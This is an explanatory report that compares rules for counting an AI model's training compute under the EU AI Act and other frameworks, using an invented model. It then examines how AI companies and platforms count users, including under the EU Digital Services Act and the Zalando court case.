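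The guidelines also define training compute more narrowly for general-purpose models without systemic risk, counting only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Developers use this count to check whether a model passes 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough test for calling a model general-purpose. The invented model's narrow total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer can't use that number to escape the 10^25 threshold, because the Commission requires the wider count for that test. But a developer that put 9.6 × 10^24 in a press release would be using an official definition of training compute correctly, and most readers would compare the figure with 10^25 and conclude that the model was exempt.

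The narrow definition also leaves unclear how to count reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues discuss AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on the result took about 10^11, some 540 times less. They would count both, because the games were useful mainly for training that particular program at that stage. A developer using the narrow EU definition could argue that only the smaller amount directly updated the parameters. That argument fails under the wider definition, because the self-play contributed to what the program could do.

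### The same model under other rules

*Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends that developers leave out repeated operations and discarded versions of a model. It doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. If that means they don't count, the invented model comes to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The brief also recommends that a developer with several versions of one model above a threshold report only the best of them every six months, to avoid having to assess each one. The developer decides which is best, and that won't always be the version that took the most compute.

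Erben and colleagues also advised leaving synthetic data out. They would count computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Generating ordinary synthetic data does neither, since a developer could use the data to train any model. They acknowledged that the AI Act's explanatory text includes synthetic data generation in the count, and the Commission followed that text. Under their proposal, a developer could also skip detailed tracking of smaller items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Post-training is 12.5% of 9.6 × 10^24, so the developer could apparently report pre-training alone.

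Casper and colleagues would count almost all the compute in the example, including the teacher's, for a total of 6.46 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher accounts for 77% of that total.

| Rule | What it includes | Invented model's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, using the 20% allowance | Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| EU definition for models without systemic risk | Pre-training and post-training | 9.6 × 10^24 |
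| Frontier Model Forum, if silence means exclusion | Pre-training and post-training | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Counting only the synthetic samples kept | The above plus a tenth of the synthetic data | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| EU definition for the 10^25 threshold | Pre-training, post-training and all private synthetic data | 1.26 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues | The above plus the abandoned run and the teacher | 6.5 × 10^25 |

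California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The invented model is far below that threshold. But if every number in the example were ten times larger, the activities on California's list would total 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold, while the EU total would be 1.26 × 10^26. A regulator could argue that generating the data was part of the original training run, but the statute doesn't mention synthetic data. SB 53 also covers both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point ones, which could matter if developers start to train models largely with integer arithmetic.

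### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the developer's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the reported one. A developer could therefore report 9.7 × 10^24 for the invented model, under the threshold, when the true figure is 1.26 × 10^25. The margin would allow a true figure of up to 1.261 × 10^25.

That report would still break the rule if the developer's records showed 1.26 × 10^25, because 9.7 × 10^24 would not be its best judgement. The margin is for developers who can't be precise, especially those estimating before training has begun. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which an investigator can check.

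The rule is weaker when a developer is honestly unsure. Suppose its best estimate is 9.7 × 10^24 and it thinks the true figure could be 30% higher or lower. There might be a 40% or 45% chance that the model is over the threshold, but the guidelines only tell the developer to act on its best estimate. It has to keep monitoring and notify the Commission if the total crosses 10^25. But monitoring may not resolve uncertainty that comes from the method rather than from future plans.

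The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the public draft from April 2025, accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The Frontier Model Forum uses the same limit. It covers only shortcuts in the arithmetic, such as ignoring minor operations, and not uncertainty in the inputs, so it is less strict than it looks next to the 30% figure. An overall margin of 5% would be unrealistic because two accepted methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4.

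### Did the Commission drop teacher models from the count?

The final guidelines expressly exclude teacher models, but the April draft hadn't counted them either. Under the draft, a developer would count work that was part of training or fed directly into it, such as generating synthetic data, and would leave out research and test runs before the main pre-training run. The draft didn't mention teachers or distillation, so someone could have argued that a teacher's training fed into the student's. The express exclusion rules out that argument. This comparison covers only the two public texts, not the intermediate version the Commission showed member states on 30 June 2025.

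Leaving the teacher's compute out of the total is defensible, because counting it would bring in many models that nobody needs to worry about. Even the total for DeepSeek's smallest R1 student would include all the compute behind R1. A small company that trained a customer-service model on a few thousand answers from a 5 × 10^25 FLOP teacher would have to notify the Commission that its model might be among the most capable in the world.

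But excluding all of the teacher's compute ignores how much a student can gain from it. If Pistillo and Villalobos are right about the size of that gain, a student with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP of its own might perform like a model with several times that amount. The EU partly addresses this. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. It also treats a developer's work after a large pre-training run as further development of the same model, and mentions distillation as one technique that blurs the line between models. If a company distils its own large model, the duties that apply to the teacher may therefore also apply to the student.

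The rules are less clear when the student has a large pre-training run of its own, as the invented model does. The draft treated a model from a separate large pre-training run by the same developer as a distinct model. The final guidelines don't repeat this, but they still treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, which suggests that such a model is still distinct. If so, the exclusion matters most for large students with their own pre-training run and for students of other companies' models.

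The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a better compromise. A model distilled from a frontier model would also count as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. This would cover large student models but not tiny ones, without anyone having to add the teacher's FLOP to the student's. Governor Hochul signed the law that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's.

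### Publishing the data to lower the figure

The exclusion for public synthetic data is the easiest to exploit. The Commission excludes such data because it may be impossible to tell apart from everything else on the internet. That makes sense when a developer crawls the web and picks up text that other people's models wrote, but not for the developer's own data, because the developer knows where that came from.

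The guidelines don't distinguish between the two cases. If the invented model's developer published its synthetic data, the total would drop by 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, to 9.6 × 10^24, and the model would fall below the threshold without having changed. Publishing about 87% of the data, measured by the compute used to generate it, would be enough.

If a developer publishes its data, rivals can train on it too. A teacher model with 500 billion parameters can generate about 3 trillion tokens for 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, using two operations per parameter for each token. The developer keeps 300 billion of those tokens. They make up only about 4% of the new model's training data, but the developer must value them if it spent almost a quarter of its counted compute to get them. Some developers would rather accept the extra duties than give the data away. Others publish their data sets anyway, so they can use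 the exemption without giving up anything more.

It is also unclear whether the developer would have to publish the rejected samples. If it released only the tenth it kept, it could argue that its training data was public and that the compute for the other nine tenths no longer counted. The Commission could reply that the rejected samples are still private and were needed to choose the good ones. The guidelines support either reading. Casper and colleagues' proposed limit on a developer's own recent releases would remove most of the benefit of releasing the samples.

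Developers object that counting synthetic data is impractical. They generate many data sets for different purposes, filter and mix them, and may not know how much of the compute behind a given set ended up in the final mixture. Erben and colleagues add that the rule shouldn't favour a company that buys data over one that makes its own. Both objections are reasons to allow rough estimates, as the 30% margin does, but neither seems strong enough to justify leaving the data out, because a developer could then move as much work as it liked from training into data generation. Counting only the kept samples would be almost as bad. It gives 9.9 × 10^24 for the invented model, and the more samples a developer discarded, the less of its work the figure would include.

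### Abandoned runs, repeated operations and monitoring

The Commission's treatment of rejected samples seems inconsistent with its treatment of rejected models. A developer may leave out compute that improves the model only through lessons its staff learned. The hypothetical developer could therefore leave out its abandoned run if the engineers found a mistake and started again, but not if they reused the run's parameters. If the final run had started from a copy saved a quarter of the way through the abandoned one, that quarter, 5 × 10^23 FLOP, would count. Even with the synthetic data published, the total would rise to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

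Training several complete candidates and releasing the best is harder to classify, and the guidelines don't mention it. If the candidates are like the 100 samples, the developer should count them all, because it needed them all to find the best one. Under the reasoning behind the exclusion, it would leave out the rejected candidates, because they contributed no parameters to the released model, only knowledge of which one was better. Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded branches. The comparison with samples seems stronger when the candidates are close to full size.

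Leaving out repeated operations is easier to justify. Chips often lack the memory to store intermediate results from the forward pass, so they discard them and calculate them again during the backward pass. If a developer does this throughout, it adds roughly one extra forward pass, or 2PD on top of 6PD. The invented pre-training run would grow from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. The resulting model is the same, so counting the extra third would penalise developers whose chips have less memory. But a chip-based estimate includes the repeated work unless the developer subtracts it, whereas 6PD never includes it. Two developers can therefore follow the guidelines' formulas without making an arithmetical mistake and report figures a third apart for identical models.

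The exclusion for diagnostic work covers evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It probably also covers monitoring during training, although the guidelines don't name it. If so, monitoring a model's answers wouldn't push a developer over the threshold. Safety training isn't exempt. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks. Erben and colleagues advise against this because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and nobody can reliably separate the two effects. The Commission's line between testing a model and changing it seems easier to apply than one based on the developer's purpose.

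The exclusion for reward models covers only their training. The compute they use to score answers during reinforcement learning arguably falls under the general rule, since the scores shape the final model. Excluding the training is harmless while reward models are much smaller than the model they help train, but it would be harder to defend if a developer trained a very large one for a single project.

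### When one company modifies another's model

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with the duties that brings, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional and presents the high threshold as a way to let companies build on existing models. If the original has no systemic risk, a company that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes. If the original has systemic risk, so does the modified version, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

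The Commission chose one-third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, though it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. That is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for the US. Their evidence was thin, but the Commission's guidelines give no measurements to support one-third.

The draft had a second test that the final version lacks. A company that modified a model below the 10^25 threshold would have taken on the full systemic-risk duties if the original compute and its own added up to more than 10^25, provided it knew or should have known the original figure. Without that test, two companies can cross the threshold together without either having to notify anyone. Suppose the invented model's developer publishes its synthetic data and counts 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A second company that fine-tunes the model with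 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP stays under the one-third bar of 3.2 × 10^24, even though the combined total is 1.26 × 10^25. The gap is modest, because two companies could reach at most about 1.33 × 10^25 this way.

If the second company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines replace the one-third test with a fixed threshold. For an original model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The same fine-tuning would then exceed the threshold by a factor of about 90. Whether the original developer publishes a compute figure can therefore determine whether its customers have legal duties.

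Pistillo and Villalobos also describe model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training. The EU rule on reusing parameters covers this, at least when the company doing it is the provider of the expanded model. The rule doesn't cover another route they list, making a model more capable by having it use more compute on each answer. The AI Act's explanatory text refers to activities "prior to deployment", so a model's training compute stays the same even if it uses a hundred times more compute on every question.

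### What has changed since enforcement began

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it doesn't appear to have revised the counting rules since then. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of that summer's amendments to the Act, lists new deadlines and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, but no change to how developers count compute. It dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, since the guidelines carry the date 18 July 2025.

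On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither group concerned compute figures. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests, so outsiders can't tell whether any had reported a model just below the threshold.

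There has been more pressure to change the threshold than the counting rules. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. Erben and colleagues had already recommended 10^26 FLOP, so that the regulator could focus on the most advanced models. At that level, the invented model would be exempt under every rule in the table, including the one that counts its teacher. Developers of models trained with around ten times as much compute would then face the same choices about what to count.

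## Who is counted as a user of an AI service?

Companies mostly choose their own rules for whom to count when they announce user figures for their AI services, whereas the European Commission has specified which computing work counts toward a training compute figure.

Suppose that in one month a service records 40 million signed-in accounts and 20 million logged-out identifiers, most of them browser cookies. Half of the identifiers belong to people the company has already counted. Another 12 million people use the company's model only through other firms' apps. Depending on which groups it includes and whether it removes duplicates, the company could report as few as 40 million users or as many as 72 million.

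| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Signed-in accounts only | 40 million |
| Accounts, plus logged-out identifiers without the duplicates | 50 million |
| Accounts, plus all logged-out identifiers | 60 million |
| Accounts, plus logged-out identifiers without the duplicates, plus people in other firms' apps | 62 million |
| Accounts, plus all logged-out identifiers, plus people in other firms' apps | 72 million |

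The largest total is 80% above the smallest. The best figure for how many people the model reaches is 62 million, while an advertiser whose ads appear only to signed-in users should use 40 million. The totals of 60 and 72 million are harder to defend, and they are false if the company calls them people, because 10 million of the identifiers don't represent additional people.

A real company would struggle to calculate the 62 million figure. It can't see which cookies are duplicates or who uses the other firms' apps, so it would have to estimate both adjustments. The 40 and 60 million figures come from its own logs. A company that prefers numbers it can prove therefore has an innocent reason to publish a figure that is further from the actual number of people.

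### Accounts, browsers and people

Because companies count accounts and browsers, a family that shares one tablet can look like one user, and a person with a work account, a personal account and a logged-out phone can look like three. Twitter once corrected three years of user counts because it had counted a person's linked accounts as separate users.

Google's figures for its search engine show how large the duplication can get. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU, whom it calls active recipients. Google's *Information about Monthly Active Recipients under the Digital Services Act (EU)* (2025) reports 355.7 million signed-in accounts and 424.4 million signed-out sessions for the search engine in the second half of 2024. These add up to 780.1 million, while the EU has 449.2 million people.

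Google does not fully remove duplicates within or between its signed-in and signed-out counts, so it warned readers not to add them and said that each is too high even on its own. Signed-in accounts aren't the same as people either, since YouTube had 459.2 million of them in the EU, about 10 million more than the EU's population. In Germany, which has roughly 83 million people, YouTube had 265.3 million signed-out sessions.

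Google leaves the duplicates in for privacy reasons. To recognise the same person on a phone, a laptop and a logged-out browser, it would have to track them across all three, which the law doesn't require. This is a good reason not to produce an exact count, but Google could ask a sample of volunteers how many accounts and browsers they use, and publish an estimate of the overlap based on their answers next to the raw counts.

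Goodwin, in *ChatGPT search has 41 million average monthly users in EU*, added both counts anyway and concluded that Google's search engine was nearly 20 times bigger than ChatGPT's search feature, which had 41.3 million monthly recipients. With signed-in accounts alone, the ratio is 8.6. Even if every EU resident used Google, it would be about 11. Goodwin's ratio could be right only if OpenAI's 41.3 million recipients were fewer than 24 million people, which is possible because OpenAI's count may also contain duplicates.

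*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's best public account of how it counts users. According to a footnote, the company counted logins and cookies. The paper's growth figures change definition partway through. It gives more than 100 million logged-in weekly users one year after ChatGPT's launch and almost 350 million after two years, apparently also logged in. For the end of July 2025 it gives more than 700 million total users, which includes people without an account. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to logged-out visitors in April 2024.

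The 700 million figure includes logged-out users and the 350 million figure does not, so the number of users did not necessarily double in eight months. The study describes logged-out users only as a minority. If they made up a fifth of the 700 million, logged-in users would have grown from 350 to 560 million, or by 60%.

Chatterji and colleagues excluded logged-out users from their analysis of what people do with ChatGPT because they had no messages from those users before March 2025. They also excluded people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and anyone who gave their age as under 18. So their finding that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work describes signed-in adults. People who ask one quick question without logging in may well behave differently. The researchers' user count is also too narrow, since it covers the consumer plans but not Business,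 Enterprise or Education.

The study equates its 700 million users with about 10% of the world's adults. The 700 million is a count of accounts and browsers, which probably overstates the number of people, according to a footnote in the study. If a fifth of the 700 million were duplicates, the share would be about 8%.

### How often, and doing what?

The period over which users are counted matters as much as the identifier. In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's AI assistant had 400 million monthly users and 185 million weekly users (techyes' *Openai chatgpt 200 million weekly users*), so fewer than half of its monthly users used it in a given week. Daily figures are lower still. Gadget Review's *Google Reveals Gemini Has 350 Million Monthly Users* reports evidence from an antitrust case against Google that the Gemini assistant had 350 million monthly users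 in early 2025 but only about 35 million daily users. Google could have truthfully announced either number, although the monthly figure is about ten times the daily one.

A company also has to decide what someone must do in the period it measures to count as a user. The loosest rule counts anyone who is shown an AI feature, a stricter one counts anyone who opens it, and the strictest common rule counts only people who send a prompt.

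Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results, whether or not the person searching wanted one. In PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says they have over 2.5 billion monthly active users. "Active" here must mean little more than having searched for something. AI Mode, a conversational part of Search that people choose to enter, had over a billion. Adding the Gemini app's billion would bring the total to 4.5 billion, but many people use all three, so the number of distinct users could be anywhere from 2.5 billion to 4.5 billion.

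Even this distinction between being shown a feature and choosing it may not last. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Pichai said in October 2026 that Google is merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search into one experience. Once they are merged, Google could reasonably count everyone who searches as an AI user, and outsiders couldn't tell which of them had chosen to use AI.

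The Gemini app's count is stricter because people have to open the app or its website, though The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* notes that once a month is enough. Google's August 2026 announcement, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, did not define a user.

Google's announcement mentions more than 100 million Gemini users on Apple's iOS. Gizmodo's *Google Gemini Just Hit One Billion Monthly Users in Record Speed* infers that most of the others are on Android, where the app often comes pre-installed. Pre-installation makes it much easier to become a user by accident, though owning the phone isn't enough to make someone a user. The Next Web calls the iOS number the strongest that Google released, because Google doesn't control what Apple installs. That seems right as evidence of deliberate use, but the number understates the total, since plenty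 of Android owners must open Gemini on purpose.

Accidental use is a bigger concern for Meta, which has built its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta claimed a billion monthly users in 2025. Epoch AI wrote in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) that it couldn't tell how many of them had triggered the assistant once by mistake. In Epoch AI's poll of US voters, 35% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini, while far fewer had used Meta's assistant. Epoch AI acknowledged that this is weak evidence against Meta's claim, because WhatsApp is most popular outside the US.

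Microsoft has published both a strict and a loose count of its AI users. On an earnings call in October 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported 150 million monthly users of the company's Copilot assistants and 900 million monthly users of AI features across all its products. A journalist could have quoted either figure as the number of people using Microsoft's AI.

Counting only people who enter a prompt would exclude most accidental users, and it is probably the best single test of deliberate use. But it would also exclude everyone who only reads an AI summary and believes it. Someone worried about how much of the public's information passes through one company should care about those readers at least as much as about people who type questions, so the looser count is more useful for that purpose.

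### Paid seats, other firms' apps and software agents

Companies that sell AI to employers often count seats, meaning licences for individual employees. Google said early in 2026 that it had sold more than eight million seats of Gemini Enterprise, the business version of Gemini, within four months of launch (Google's *Q4 earnings call*). A firm that buys 10,000 seats adds 10,000 to that total, even if only 3,000 of its staff ever log in.

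Seat counts can also understate use at work. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said their employer gave them access to a chatbot. Many of the rest presumably used free or personal accounts. Those people appear in the consumer figures, so adding seats to consumer users counts some people twice, and looking at who pays doesn't separate work from leisure.

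People who use an AI model through another company's software are the hardest to count. When a travel firm builds a chatbot on an AI company's model, the chatbot sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The AI company can see that the travel firm is a customer and how much text the model processes for it, but usually not how many travellers are asking questions.

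Companies report API traffic in tokens, which measure how much the models process but indicate almost nothing about how many people use them. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts Google's traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. That is about 46 trillion a day. If each person used 10,000 tokens a day, this would be enough for 4.6 billion people. If the traffic all came from programming agents that each used 50 million tokens a day, there would be fewer than a million of them.

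The invented service therefore couldn't count the 12 million people who use its model through other firms' apps unless those firms shared their user numbers. Those numbers would have the same problems with accounts, cookies and time periods. They would also overlap, because one person might use three apps built on the same model. An honest company might report 50 million users and say that an unknown number of other people use its model through other firms.

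Bots and AI agents add to user counts. A script that visits a service without logging in or storing cookies looks like a new browser every time. A company can filter out the bots it recognises, but readers need to know whether it did. Google's announcement about the Gemini app doesn't mention bots.

With agents, it isn't obvious who should count as an active user. Someone who sets up an assistant to check flight prices every morning might be "active" every day after making one decision. Google says that on Android, Gemini can carry out tasks in more than 40 popular apps, such as booking a ride. The ride company presumably records an active user, though the account holder may not have opened its app. Counting that person seems reasonable for measuring how many people benefit from the service, but wrong for measuring how many look at its screens, which is what advertisers pay for.

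### What the companies publish

The figures below are each company's most recent. They differ in almost every respect, so ranking the companies by them would be a mistake.

| Service | Published figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion users (November 2026) | Week | Logins and logged-out browsers, if OpenAI still counts as it did in 2025 |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion users (October 2026) | Month | People who open the app or its website |
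| Google AI Overviews | Over 2.5 billion users (2026) | Month | Apparently anyone who is shown a summary |
| Google AI Mode | Over 1 billion users (2026) | Month | People who use the conversational part of Search |
| Meta AI | 1 billion users (2025) | Month | Includes use inside Meta's messaging and social apps |
| Microsoft's Copilots | 150 million users (October 2025) | Month | A family of assistants for work, programming and personal use |
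| Claude | About 40 million customers (November 2026) | Not given | Consumers and businesses together |

OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, gave the 1.2 billion figure on 2 November, according to Sacra. The company was already citing 1.2 billion in late September, so either growth had paused or the figure was rounded too coarsely to show it. Google likewise announced that Gemini had passed a billion on 11 August and still listed "1B+" in its results on 28 October, when the true number could have been 1.01 billion or 1.09 billion. Rijo notes that Google wrote in the earnings release only that the app "has reached one billion users", and that readers had to open the accompanying presentation to learn that the figure was monthly.

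In June, several outlets reported that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users. The figure doesn't seem to have come from OpenAI, though some outlets presented it as the company's own. According to Martin Cid Magazine, it was an estimate by Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, and covered only the app, not the website. Comparing it with OpenAI's February figure therefore mixes an outside estimate of monthly users with the company's own count of weekly users.

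In July, OpenAI announced that it had a billion users, without saying over what period it had counted them. TechSpot guessed that the figure was weekly. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum later supported that guess, telling The Verge that ChatGPT "hit a billion a week in July", though OpenAI has also dated the milestone to August. McCallum declined to give a monthly total.

ChatGPT appears to be 20% ahead of Gemini in the headline user figures. If Gemini's monthly users came back as often as Meta's did in 2024, Gemini would have about 460 million weekly users, and ChatGPT would have 2.6 times as many. That calculation uses a two-year-old ratio from a different product, so it shows only how much the choice between weekly and monthly counts could matter. Rijo cites an estimate by the research firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% of Americans' prompts to seven assistants in June 2026 and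 Gemini received 30%, which gives ChatGPT about 1.7 times as many. OpenAI said earlier in the year that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app.

The Next Web argues that if Google keeps quoting monthly user figures while OpenAI quotes weekly ones, readers can conclude that OpenAI is ahead. Google was still quoting monthly figures in October. The lack of a weekly figure suggests that OpenAI is ahead, but Google reported Gemini's users by the month long before OpenAI reached a billion weekly users, and its figures would be harder to follow if it changed its measure every time someone asked.

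Comparisons with Claude are even less reliable. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gemini's 900 million users were on a par with ChatGPT's and nearly 30 times the estimated web traffic of Claude. The first comparison sets Gemini's monthly users against ChatGPT's weekly users. The second divides Gemini's users by Claude's web traffic, although much of Claude's use comes from businesses whose staff may never open its website. Web traffic can also misrepresent a single product's growth. Epoch AI found that visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled, probably because people had moved to the app.

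Anthropic's figure of 40 million "customers" also leaves unclear how many people use Claude. The number could be close to 40 million if each employee at a company counts separately, but far higher if an employer with 5,000 staff counts as one customer.

### ChatGPT search in the EU

OpenAI publishes one user figure for a fixed product, region and period. Under the Digital Services Act, it has to report how many users ChatGPT search has in the EU each month, averaged over six months. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. If each user were a separate person, that would be about 41% of the EU's population.

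The page shows only the latest figure, so anyone who wants the earlier ones has to find them in archived copies and news reports. For example, The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* took the first figure from a screenshot.

| Six months ending | Average monthly recipients in the EU | Compared with the previous figure | Who could use ChatGPT search |
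|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | – | Testers of a prototype; paying users on the last day |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7 times | Paying users, then all signed-in users, then everyone |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.9 times | Everyone |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 1.3 times | Everyone |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 1.2 times | Everyone |

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) is dated 31 October 2024, the last day of the period that the first figure, 11.2 million, covers. Until then, only testers had a prototype, called SearchGPT, which Thurrott (2025) dates to that July. Since OpenAI's EU page defines ChatGPT search as "our online search features", the 11.2 million probably consists mostly of people whose questions triggered ChatGPT's older web-browsing tools. If so, the first two figures in the series count users of different products.

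Gülen (2025), in *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*, described the increase from 11.2 million to 41.3 million users as taking six months. The periods those two figures cover end five months apart, and both include October 2024.

During the second period, OpenAI opened the feature first to Plus and Team subscribers, then to all signed-in users on 16 December, and then to people without an account on 5 February 2025. The six-month average therefore includes months when most people couldn't use the feature. If October and November stayed at the old level of 11.2 million, the other four months must have averaged about 56 million to bring the overall average up to 41.3 million.

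The 120.4 million figure is 2.9 times the published average but only 2.1 times 56 million. The staged release could explain the difference between those two multiples. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide also roughly doubled between January and August 2025, according to Epoch AI, so this growth could explain much of the remaining increase. It might explain less in Europe, because Epoch AI expected slower growth in rich countries, where many people already used ChatGPT.

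Everyone in the EU has had access to ChatGPT search since February 2025, so wider availability can't explain its growth since then. Between the periods ending in September 2025 and September 2026, its EU recipients grew by 54%. ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users rose by 50%, from 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion a year later. The rates are similar, so the recent growth in search may simply reflect growth in ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't publish a figure for all its EU users that could confirm this.

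Changes OpenAI makes to ChatGPT are another possible cause. ChatGPT can search the web without being asked, so a person may become a recipient of ChatGPT search without requesting a search. If OpenAI adjusted the model to search the web more often, the figure would rise even if the same people asked the same questions. The company said earlier in 2026 that search usage had "nearly tripled in a year", but it didn't say whether it was counting people or searches.

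The 185.6 million figure also leaves out anyone in the EU who uses ChatGPT without triggering a search, so it must be lower than the total number of ChatGPT users there. It is unclear how OpenAI treats duplicates. Goodwin quotes OpenAI's wording from early 2025, which said the service had "in combination approximately 41.3 million" recipients. OpenAI may have added two counts, perhaps of signed-in and logged-out users, which Google warned readers not to do. The current page doesn't include the phrase "in combination" or explain the method.

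OpenAI adds that it calculated the average solely to comply with the law, and that the figure "should not be relied upon or used for other purposes". Google says its figures can't be compared with those of other providers because providers have used different methods. Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act information* warns that its figure of 155 million monthly users for the Bing search engine may differ from other figures the company publishes.

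The warnings are fair for comparisons between companies. ChatGPT search appears to have overtaken Bing in the EU, but nobody outside the two firms can tell how much of the difference comes from how each counts its users. OpenAI's warning is a much weaker reason to ignore its figure altogether. The European Commission relied on that figure when it designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August, and it covers a stated product, region and period. OpenAI has attached no such warning to the 1.2 billion weekly users it cites to advertisers, a figure it explains much less fully.

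## What happened when legal duties depended on user counts?

OpenAI publishes its EU user figure for ChatGPT search under the Digital Services Act, which has required such figures at least once every six months since 17 February 2023. When a service reaches an average of 45 million monthly active recipients, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission designates it as "very large". Its owner must then assess each year the risks it poses to society, undergo outside audits, publish a searchable archive of its adverts and pay the Commission an annual fee. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual sales.

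A company near the 45 million user threshold has a reason to want a low count, and it does the counting itself. The Commission can ask how the company reached its figure and use other information if it doesn't believe the answer. In several disputes since 2023, one side's figure was at least twice the other's, and the threshold fell between them.

### Who is an active recipient?

An active recipient of an online platform is anyone who has asked the platform to host information or has encountered information that it hosts. The definition for a search engine is narrower and covers only people who have submitted a query and then seen indexed results.

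In early 2023, before the first figures were due, European Commission officials answered companies' questions about these definitions in *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients*, which binds neither the Commission nor the courts. Under this guidance, someone who scrolls past listings in an online shop counts even if they buy nothing and never log in. Traders and advertisers also count, because they ask the platform to host their listings and adverts. People who come across a platform's content only incidentally, through another company's links or search results, do not count.

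Companies should avoid counting the same person twice "where possible", but the Act doesn't allow them to track people to do this. They may leave out bots they have the technical means to identify, but they don't have to. Two services with the same visitors could therefore publish different figures and both follow the guidance. A service that keeps less data about its visitors will also tend to report more of them.

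The guidance is also unclear about the period to count. It describes the published figure as an average of monthly counts over six months, but elsewhere it tells platforms to reflect everyone who engaged with the service at least once in the previous six months. Suppose 60 million people each visit a site once in six months, spread evenly. The monthly average is 10 million, but the six-month total is 60 million, which is above the threshold. The Act's wording, "average monthly active recipients", supports using the monthly average.

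The Act lets the Commission settle such questions in a delegated act, which sets detailed, binding rules that the European Parliament and EU governments can block. The Commission hadn't adopted one for user counts when companies began challenging its decisions in court.

### Zalando: 83 million or 31 million?

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside products from outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' part is an online platform under the Act, because it is the only part where Zalando hosts other people's information. About 83.3 million people a month used the whole site. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Zalando multiplied that total by the outside sellers' share of sales, 37%, to get about 30.8 million recipients. The Commission used the full total and designated Zalando in April 2023.

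The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, sided with the Commission in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) gives the main reason. Zalando couldn't separate the visitors who had seen outside sellers' information from those who hadn't, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same item, they shared a product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

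The sales share was a poor stand-in anyway, because people look at many more products than they buy. Suppose 37% of the products people view come from outside sellers, and visitors browse at random. Someone who views one product has a 37% chance of seeing an outside seller's item. The chance rises to 60% with two products, or 50 million people, and to 90% with five, or 75 million. Real shoppers don't browse at random, and some may look only at brands that Zalando stocks itself, so the true number could be lower. But Zalando's estimate would be right only if most visitors saw very little of the site.

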